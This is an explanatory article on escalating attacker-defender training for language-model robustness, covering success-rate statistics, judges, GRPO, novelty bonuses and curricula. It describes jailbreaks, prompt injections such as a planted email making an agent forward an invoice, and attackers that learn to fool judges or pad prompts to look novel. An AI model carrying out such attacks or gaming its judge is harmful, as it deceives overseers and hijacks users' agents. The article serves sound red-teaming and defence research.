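# Escalating attacker-defender training and whether it makes the defenders robust

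## Attackers, defenders and what counts as robust

Escalating attacker-defender training is a method for making an AI model harder to misuse or hijack. Developers train one model, the attacker, to produce inputs that make another model, the defender, fail. They then train the defender to behave correctly despite those inputs. They repeat both steps in an escalation loop, so that each model keeps facing a newer version of the other. Developers often also give extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones and shift training towards the cases the defender still gets wrong. Most recent work on the method concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

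Escalating attacker-defender training is meant to produce harder attacks each round and, eventually, a robust defender. A training run directly shows only that the defender beats the attacker it trained with, and someone with a different idea may still get through. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that even 6,000 failed attacks offer no guarantee against a more sophisticated attempt. Statistically, 6,000 independent failures limit the success rate of similar attempts to roughly 0.05% at most, but they don't limit the success rate of other kinds of attempt.

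### Attacks, judges and rewards

The relevant attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain content that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a bad actor tries to divert the system from what its user wants. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker that OpenAI trained, divides prompt injections into direct and indirect ones. A direct injection is in the user's message and is meant to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection is in third-party material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool.

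The deliberate search for such failures is called red teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Red teaming of language models began largely as manual work. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), for example, released 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In an escalation loop, a model does this work instead.

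Attacker-defender training also needs a judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For an indirect injection, a simple program can sometimes check whether the agent carried out the planted action. For a jailbreak, the judge has to assess free text, so it is usually another model. The judge's verdicts become numerical rewards for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. A bad judge therefore trains both the attacker and the defender toward the wrong behavior, and also makes the reported results unreliable.

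A poor judge can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while a language model following written scoring instructions counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the three target models and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

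### Counting successes

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attacks that succeed. ASR@1 allows one attempt per test case. ASR@k allows k attempts and counts a case as broken if any of them succeeds. For n cases, with J(i, t) = 1 when the judge rules that attempt t on case i succeeded,

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(i,t)=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le k\right]$$

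ASR@k is a share of cases, not of attempts, and it can only rise with k. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The defender survives one attempt with probability 0.95 and ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, so ASR@10 is about 40%. After a hundred attempts it is over 99%. In general, ASR@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Real attempts are not independent, mostly because cases differ in difficulty. Say the attacker has a 10% chance on half of the cases and no chance on the rest. The average is still 5%, but ASR@10 is now about 33% and can never pass 50%, however many attempts are made. Any spread in difficulty pulls the curve below the simple formula, since the easy cases break early and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in jailbreaking data. On any single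 prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over prompts generally shrinks much more slowly, along a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the average does not follow a clean power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread by drawing each prompt's success rate from a Beta distribution.

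Attempts may also be near-copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run that used one attack wording per request and turned off the target's sampling randomness, so a hundred draws amounted to little more than one. By contrast, Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that could see each result and revise its attack succeeded more often than one making separate attempts.

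The table below gives published figures for the net effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that Anthropic model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes later tests of two newer models. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, using the formula for independent attempts.

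| Defender | Attempts (k) | ASR@1 | ASR@k, measured | ASR@k, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 rows come from a different benchmark, so the table does not rank the models. The Opus 5 prediction is based on a heavily rounded 0.2%. Still, the gap at 100 attempts is clear. Over a third of the cases withstood all 100 attempts, which the single-attempt rate would not have suggested.

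Judge errors can inflate an attack success rate (ASR), especially when each case gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report about 63% of cases as broken after 100 attempts, even if every reply was harmless. ASR also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical interface without added safeguards, the breach rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

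### Three tests of robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for results of very different strength. The easiest test to pass measures how often the attacker trained alongside the defender succeeds. The training run produces this success rate anyway, but a drop in it is ambiguous. The defender may have improved, or the attacker may have stagnated or kept repeating a few attacks that the defender already blocks.

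Held-out attacks, which developers keep out of the defender's training and use only to measure it, are a stricter test. How much stricter depends on what they hold out. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of their attacker's prompts and tested on the stronger half, so the same attacker wrote both halves. They also ran two harder tests, one on an entire withheld domain, coding agents, and one on attacks written by people. But a held-out set is fixed, and whoever wrote it had not studied the defender being tested.

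A fresh adaptive attacker is built or trained against the finished defender, outside the training loop, and can change tactics in response to what it finds. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this kind of test makes a claim of robustness convincing, and that the attacker should know the defence and have plenty of computing power. They attacked 12 published defences and reached an ASR above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. One defence against prompt injection, Meta SecAlign, allowed 2% of the attacks in a static benchmark and 96% of those from a search tuned against it. Most of the 12 defences did not come from an escalation loop, so the results don't establish whether such loops produce robust defenders. They do show that a low ASR on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand a new attacker.

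Even this test can refute a claim of robustness but can't confirm it, since a fresh attacker may fail only because it wasn't good enough. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human red-teamers on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the red-teamers collectively succeeded every time.

### From image classifiers to language models

The method began with image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, and kept regenerating the altered ones to work against the current version of the model. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly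 helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the gain came from targeting the model's actual weaknesses. The improvement was measured against the same type of attack used in training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the contest into a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

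Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest. Training solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the result is close to zero, almost no allowed change fools the network.

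The guarantee covers only the set S of allowed changes, which Mądry and colleagues defined by limiting how much each pixel may change. It also depends on finding the worst change in S. They searched for it by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that raises the loss. Searches from 100,000 random starting points per image reached similar loss values, which they took as evidence, though not proof, that no attack of this type would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the trained networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on a harder set of small photographs.

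An attack on a language model can be almost any text, so nobody can write down a useful set S of allowed attacks. Nasr and colleagues still describe gradient-based search against these models as unreliable. A trained attacker therefore has to approximate the inner maximum, and the defender trains only against the attacks it finds.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could play the attacker. The attacker wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Without special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40% in the most aggressive setting, but 78% of those questions contained the same word. This is an early case of narrowing, a fall in the variety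 of attacks an attacker produces. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on what they found, but suggested training both models jointly to repeatedly find and fix failures.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, built a loop of this kind at Meta, starting from about 2,400 hand-written prompts, some of which they kept for evaluation. In each round the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the defender answered them. Reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness, and the team used these scores to select successful attacks for training the attacker and good answers for training the defender. On the evaluation prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% over four rounds. Human annotators found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Their figures are more trustworthy, because the safety model behind the first pair of figures had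 also been used to choose the training data. The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round, from 29.7% to 31.9%, before dropping to 10.2% in the fourth. The team then stopped because too few useful failures remained to train on, and they guessed that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop.

Researchers fall into roughly three camps on whether a loop can do better than that. Optimists such as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, hold that updating both sides in the same run drives the attacker to find new attacks and the defender towards a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own). At that equilibrium, a reward model would rate the defender's response to any attack as safe. Sceptics, who can point to the record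 that Nasr and colleagues compiled, expect the defender to overfit to the attackers it trains against and to fail against a new one that adapts to it. The third camp thinks loops can produce lasting robustness, but only if the attackers stay varied and neither side can fool the judge.

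## How the escalating training loop works

All three camps have much the same procedure in mind, but they disagree about what thousands of rounds of it produce. Much of the disagreement stems from design details, such as how much the loop rewards novelty and how it keeps the task from becoming impossible or trivial.

Those details are easiest to see in openly published loops. Wallace and colleagues also used self-play to train OpenAI's GPT-Red, but OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training recipe, as Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Climbing the Hill*.

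### One round, step by step

Suppose the defender is an assistant that reads a user's email. A scenario then has three parts: the user's task (summarise today's messages), a place where an outsider could plant text (one of the messages), and the action the attacker is after (forwarding an invoice to a stranger). For a jailbreak, the scenario is usually just a harmful request that the defender should refuse. One round runs roughly like this:

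```
# attacker phase: the defender is frozen
for each scenario (some new, some from the store of failures):
    attacker writes K attacks
    defender answers each attack
    judge scores each answer
    reward    = attack success, adjusted for novelty
    advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
update attacker towards attacks with positive advantage

# defender phase: the attacker is frozen
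for each scenario (harmful and harmless ones mixed):
    attacker writes one attack
    defender writes K answers
    judge scores each answer for safety and helpfulness
    advantage = as above, within these K answers
update defender towards answers with positive advantage

store the cases that either side failed; drop the solved ones
```

The two phases follow the algorithm in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). The store of failures comes from Safety Self-Play, the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

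The judge can score a reply as a plain yes or no, or on a finer scale. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-4.1 to rate each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the attacker's goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is a(c + d)/200, so scores of 10, 6 and 8 give a reward of 0.7. An equally harmful reply on an unrelated subject has a = 0 and gets no reward, so the attacker can't earn reward by steering the conversation to an easier subject.

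The defender phase needs harmless requests because a defender that saw only attacks could score perfectly by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests is known as over-refusal, and it is a common cost of safety training. Wen and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and give the defender two rewards, one for a safe answer and one for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If each is worth plus or minus 1, the totals are:

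| Request | Defender refuses | Defender complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | +2 |

A defender that behaves perfectly averages +2 per request, one that refuses everything averages +1, and one that answers everything averages 0. The reward therefore discourages blanket refusal, but less than it discourages blanket compliance. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus a small term for correct formatting. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests, and it gains when it makes one look bad enough that the defender refuses.

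### Comparing attacks within a group

A raw reward is hard to learn from. An attack that scores 0.3 may be excellent for a difficult scenario and poor for an easy one. Many of these loops use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each text only with others written for the same starting point. For K attacks on one scenario with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of attack i is

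$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ_r its standard deviation. Older methods trained a separate network to predict how much reward to expect, and the group mean now does that job.

Take 16 attacks of which 2 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The two successes together push upwards with a total of 5.3, which exactly balances the downward push from the 14 failures. The size of an individual push depends on how unusual the result was:

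| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When every attack in a group succeeds or every attack fails, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the group has no effect on training.

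Training then makes the tokens (word fragments) of high-advantage attacks more likely and those of low-advantage attacks less likely. To prevent wild jumps, GRPO limits each update. If ρ is a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so making a token from a successful attack more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain in that update. Most loops also subtract a penalty when the attacker drifts from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. This helps keep the attacker writing recognisable language.

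The same calculation applies to defenders, but researchers form the groups in different ways. Wen and colleagues compare several replies to one attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues run the whole exchange several times per scenario, so a reply may score well partly because it answered a weaker attack.

The advantage formula doesn't reward variety. Two successful attacks in a group get the same advantage whether they are near-copies or completely different, and once one approach works more often than the rest, each update makes it more common. The attacker's range of attacks therefore tends to narrow. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found this narrowing in all three of its co-training runs, and *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found it with both co-trained and frozen defenders.

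### One model or two

The attacker and the defender can be the same model. In Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu and colleagues built, one set of weights plays both roles, and Safety Self-Play works the same way. The model receives a harmful goal and writes an attack, then receives that attack as an ordinary prompt and answers it. In Safety Self-Play, the judge scores the answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the rewards are

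$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{\text{score}-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=\frac{5-\text{score}}{4}$$

A score of 4 gives the attacking role a reward of 0.75 and the defending role 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so their sum provides no training signal when they are weighted equally. The loop has to train each role's text on that role's own reward, making an attack more likely when it works and a reply more likely when it is safe.

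Wang and colleagues argue that separate attackers are worse at exposing weaknesses specific to the defender, and their defender was somewhat easier to attack when it didn't share a model with the attacker. Wen and colleagues instead use two separate models, arguing that training the same weights to attack and to refuse produces conflicting updates. The conflict is probably only partial, because the prompt specifies the model's role, and a language model can behave very differently in response to different prompts.

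Training two separate models takes more memory than training one shared model, but the two can differ in size. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender with 7 billion parameters against an attacker with 14 billion. A shared model can still act as an attacker when training ends, so a developer who released it as a defender would also be releasing the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested their shared model as an attacker and found it about as effective as the best dedicated attack system in their comparison.

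With two models, the developer must also decide when each one trains. Wen and colleagues alternate, freezing one model while the other trains. If both updated at every step, each would be learning against an opponent that had already changed. They treat the contest as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender replies after seeing the attack. In its phase, the defender looks for the best reply to each attack, while the attacker's phase looks for the attack that does best against those replies. Neither phase runs long enough to find a true optimum, so the procedure only approximates the game's solution.

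A longer phase gives the side being trained more time to adapt to its opponent, but also more time to overfit to the opponent's current version. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch between training the attacker and the defender every 10 steps, which gave slightly safer defenders on average than switching after every step. They also stop training once the attack reward levels off, because continuing risks fitting the defender to the attacker's few remaining tactics.

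AdvGame, a two-model system that Paulus and colleagues published in 2025, trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. They chose this method over GRPO because they found GRPO unstable in this setting, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did get stable runs with it.

### Paying for novelty

Since the advantage formula has no interest in variety, many developers add a novelty bonus. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Their attacker receives a prompt z and writes an attack x, the target answers with y, and training maximises the average of

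$$R(y)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_W B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_M B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

R(y) is the judge's score, here for how toxic the reply is. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model π_ref. The third is an entropy bonus, which pays more for attacks that the attacker π considered unlikely. The last two pay for being different from the set 𝒳 of all attacks written so far in training:

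$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n),\qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

SelfBLEU measures, roughly, what share of the n-word sequences in x also occur in earlier attacks. For example, "the old clock stopped at noon" and "the old clock stopped at dawn" each have five two-word sequences and share four of them, so the overlap for n = 2 is 80%. "At midday the ancient timepiece quit" shares none with the first sentence, although it means almost the same thing.

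The second bonus is meant to handle such paraphrases. An embedding model φ turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is near 1 for close paraphrases and near 0 for unrelated texts.

Adding up similarities over the whole store has a weakness. Suppose a new attack is a copy of one stored attack and unrelated to 99 others. Its average similarity is only 0.01, so the embedding bonus treats it as almost entirely new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use the closest match instead:

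$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here p_T is the current attack and p_t is an earlier one. The copy in the example has a maximum similarity of 1 and gets no novelty reward.

The subscript "style" means that the embedding has been adjusted to remove the attack's goal. An ordinary embedding mixes an attack's goal with its tactics, so an attacker could look novel by using one tactic on many subjects. Beutel and colleagues embed the attack goals in the current batch, find the directions those goals span in the embedding space, and subtract the component along those directions from each attack's embedding. The remainder should mostly reflect tactics.

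Their attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. It sees its earlier attempts at that goal and earns the diversity reward for differing from them. Hong and colleagues instead compare each attack with everything since the start of training. Because the comparison here covers only attempts at the same goal, the diversity reward alone wouldn't stop an attacker from using the same five tactics for every goal. Another reward partly makes up for this by keeping the first attack in each sequence close to an example written for that goal.

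An entropy term has no memory at all. For one token it is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. If the attacker is certain of the next token, H is 0, and if it is evenly split between two, H is about 0.69. High entropy keeps the attacker trying things, but an attacker can satisfy it by wording one trick in a thousand ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues found much the same when they added an entropy bonus: the surface framing of the attacks varied more, while the underlying strategy hardly changed.

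### When the bonus is too large

A novelty bonus rewards unusual attacks, and nonsensical attacks that fail are usually very unusual. The table below uses invented scores for three attacks and adds λ times the novelty score to the success reward. The last column instead multiplies the success reward by the novelty score.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Product |
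|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and effective | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| New and effective | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

With λ up to 1, both effective attacks score higher than the nonsense. Above 1.25, the nonsense scores higher than the familiar effective attack, and training moves the attacker towards the nonsense.

Choosing a small λ isn't always enough, because of how the group-relative advantage works. If all 16 attacks in a group fail, their rewards consist only of λ times their novelty scores B. The advantage is then

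$$\frac{\lambda B_i-\lambda\bar B}{\lambda\sigma_B}=\frac{B_i-\bar B}{\sigma_B}$$

and λ cancels out. Even a tiny bonus gives a full-sized push towards the strangest failure. Against a strong defender most groups fail completely, so this could be the usual situation early in training.

Multiplying the rewards avoids the problem, since a complete failure earns nothing however novel it is. Beutel and colleagues do this and found it the best way to keep the attacker from neglecting one of its objectives. The attacker can still trade some success for novelty. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for novelty earns 0.18, while one that scores 0.3 and 0.8 earns 0.24. *CDE* (2025), a general method for reinforcement learning in language models, still adds the rewards but caps the curiosity bonus at a fraction of the main reward, so the bonus is zero when the main reward is zero.

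In real experiments, the workable range of weights can be narrow. Hong and colleagues settled on a weight of 1.0 for each of the two similarity bonuses, which they scaled to the same range as the main reward, and 0.01 for the entropy bonus. Raising the entropy weight to 1.0 considerably reduced the share of attacks that worked. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, capping the entropy weight at 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but with a cap of 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the rest of the training signal and the attacks became incoherent.

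Attackers can also make their attacks look different without changing tactics. Beutel and colleagues' attacker padded its attacks with arbitrary text, which lowered their measured similarity, so the researchers added a penalty for length. They never let that penalty cut the reward by more than half, because the reward is a product and a factor near zero would cancel the others. Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish when they attacked models that follow instructions. Each penalty blocks a trick that someone has noticed, but a similarity score is still a proxy for what developers want, which is a new way to make the defender fail.

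### Shifting weight to what is still hard

Reweighting means changing how much each reward, opponent or stored case counts during training. It takes several forms, which solve different problems.

AdvGRPO reweights the reward channels. Its attacker has one reward for success and another for the quality of the attack prompt, which covers faithfulness to the goal, coherence and use of the assigned strategy. If the loop adds these up before computing the advantage, the channel with the larger spread drowns out the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore normalise each channel c within the group first, and only then apply the weights w_c:

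$$\hat A_i=\text{normalise}\left(\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{c,i}-\bar r_c}{\sigma_c}\right)$$

The outer normalisation runs over the whole batch. The effect is easy to see with four invented attacks, using the paper's weights of 1 for success and 0.5 for prompt quality and treating the four as the whole batch:

| Success reward | Prompt quality | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
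|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −1.05 | −1.34 |

Prompt quality makes a difference of 0.10 between otherwise equal attacks in the third column and 0.89 in the fourth, about nine times as much. This works well if the gap between 0.6 and 0.7 is real, but if the gap is just noise in the judge's scoring, separate normalisation amplifies that noise by the same factor.

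Safety Self-Play reweights old cases. When the attacking role earns too little on a goal, the system stores the goal, and when the defending role earns too little against an attack, it stores the attack. It keeps the two kinds in separate pools and picks cases to replay by the score

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where r̄_i is the latest reward on case i, n_i the number of times it has come up for replay, N the number of cases in the pool and c a constant. The first part favors cases that still go badly. The second favors cases that the model has rarely revisited.

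Suppose the pool holds 100 cases and c is 0.5. A case with a reward of 0.1 and 20 replays scores 0.90 + 0.23 = 1.13. A milder failure with a reward of 0.4 and no replays scores 0.60 + 1.07 = 1.67, so it is replayed first. If its reward doesn't change, it drops behind the harder case after four replays. Scoring cases this way keeps one hard case from taking up all the training.

After each replay, the system updates the case's reward, and it removes the case from the pool once the reward passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues intend the pool partly to keep the defender from forgetting how to block old attacks, but it no longer does this for removed cases. If the defender later loses the ability to block one of those attacks, the loop won't detect the loss until the attacker happens to produce the attack again. This leaves some room for cycling, in which both sides return to old strategies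 and each round looks like progress while the worst case stays as bad as before. Occasionally retesting removed cases would be a simple safeguard.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) reweight rare successes in *PISmith*, a method for training attackers against frozen defenders. Their reasoning is that a failed attack gives little guidance on how to succeed, while a successful one points to an actual weakness. They leave the advantage of failures alone and multiply that of successes by

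$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{if }\bar r<\tau$$

and by 1 if the mean reward r̄ is at or above the threshold τ. They give 5 as an example of γ_max. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, the earlier group with 2 successes in 16 has a multiplier of 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. The advantage of each success rises from 2.65 to 10.6, and the upward push from successes is now four times the downward push from failures.

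The same fraction, (τ − r̄)/τ, controls the method's entropy bonus, which is strongest when almost no attacks succeed and weakens as the attacker improves. The bonus switches off whenever entropy is above a cap, to keep the attacks from becoming random text.

The two devices work better together than separately. Yin and colleagues tested them with attacks on Meta SecAlign across 13 benchmarks. The average single-attempt success rate was 5% with plain GRPO, 9% with reweighting alone, 57% with the entropy bonus alone, and 87% with both. Reweighting alone adds little because the attacker finds very few successes to reweight.

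The multiplier also amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose all 16 attacks fail but the judge wrongly counts one as a success. The multiplier raises that attack's advantage from 3.87 under plain GRPO to 17.4, and the attacker learns to fool the judge.

### Keeping the difficulty within reach

All of this assumes that the groups contain something to learn from. With a yes-or-no reward, a group in which every attack fails produces no update, and neither does a group in which every attack succeeds. If each attack succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that a group of K contains both outcomes is

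$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

Yin and colleagues call such groups informative. For K = 16:

| Success rate s | Chance that a group is informative |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

At a success rate of 0.001, the attacker needs about 63 groups, or a thousand attacks, to get one useful comparison. Larger groups hardly help. With K = 64, the chance that a group gives a useful comparison rises to 6.2%, but each group uses four times as many attacks, so the number of useful comparisons per attack stays about the same.

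A good average success rate can also be misleading. If the attacker always succeeds on half of the scenarios and never on the rest, its average is 50% but no group is informative. As with ASR@k, any spread in difficulty lowers the share of informative groups for a given average, so developers need to check the success rate on each scenario.

The formula also applies to the defender, with s as the chance that a reply to a given attack is safe. When the defender wins almost every exchange, both sides run out of informative groups at about the same time. This is one way the attacker can stagnate, and a low attack success rate in training can hide that stagnation.

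Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this imbalance when they started both models from scratch. The defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They now train the attacker alone against a frozen defender before co-training the two. Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on worked examples that cover 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks.

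Graded rewards also help, because sixteen failed attacks scored from 0 to 1 can still receive different scores based on how close they came to succeeding, and the group then produces an update. However, the attacker may learn to get partial credit without ever fully succeeding.

If the defender is so strong that the attacker never succeeds, reweighting and entropy bonuses don't help, because there are no successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem, and they address it by training the attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models. Ordering the models from weak to strong isn't enough, because the attacker can master a weak model and still fail every time against the next. They therefore start training on the next model only when the share of informative groups against it is above some minimum.

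In practice they use a check that takes less compute. They freeze the attacker, try it on the remaining candidates and pick the most robust one it can beat at least occasionally. With well-chosen steps, the attacker eventually broke versions of GPT-5.6 that it had never beaten when trained against them directly. An escalation loop has no such built-in check. The defender's progress sets the difficulty of the next round, which can easily become too hard for the attacker.

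## The case that escalation produces robust defenders

Supporters of escalating training argue that ordinary safety training lags behind new attacks. Developers train a model to withstand the attacks they have collected, and then someone finds one they missed. Wen and colleagues see this as a cycle of partial repairs, each soon followed by new exploits. The collections are also small, and Wallace and colleagues argue that a model quickly learns their particular patterns but remains vulnerable to anyone who adapts. Hiring more human red-teamers helps only so much, because people can't write attacks in the volume and variety that training needs.

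A trained attacker is meant to solve both problems. It can write attacks for as long as training runs, and because its reward depends on the current defender, training pushes it towards whatever that defender gets wrong. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks that beat one defender didn't always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

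Training escalates because an attack stops earning reward once the defender learns to block it, so the attacker has to find another. The attacker finds the easy attacks first, so the remaining ones should be harder to find, and the defender then trains on those. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker facing a frozen defender has no incentive to abandon a trick that works. In one of Wallace and colleagues' runs, the attack success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block an approach and recovered when the attacker found a new one. The attacker started with simple attacks, such as text posing as a system message, and later used ones that imitated the defender's own reasoning.

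This reasoning shows that the attacker is under pressure to improve, but not that it can. If the attacker finds no successful attacks, it may have nothing to learn from. The defender also has to remember its old repairs, or the two sides may keep repeating the same cycle. Even if every step holds, the argument only shows that the defender keeps improving. To claim that the defender ends up safe, the optimists need an end point to the training, which they take from game theory.

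### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues model training as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker chooses a policy π_A for writing prompts and the defender a policy π_D for answering them. A reward model r gives each exchange −1 if the answer is unsafe and something from 0 to 1 if it is safe. If V(π_A, π_D) is the average reward when the two play each other, the defender tries to make V high and the attacker tries to make it low:

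$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

Their theorem is that if the pair (π_A\*, π_D\*) is a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt y_A,

$$r\big(y_A,\ \pi_D^*(y_A)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

At equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker would never send. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, always earns a reward of zero.

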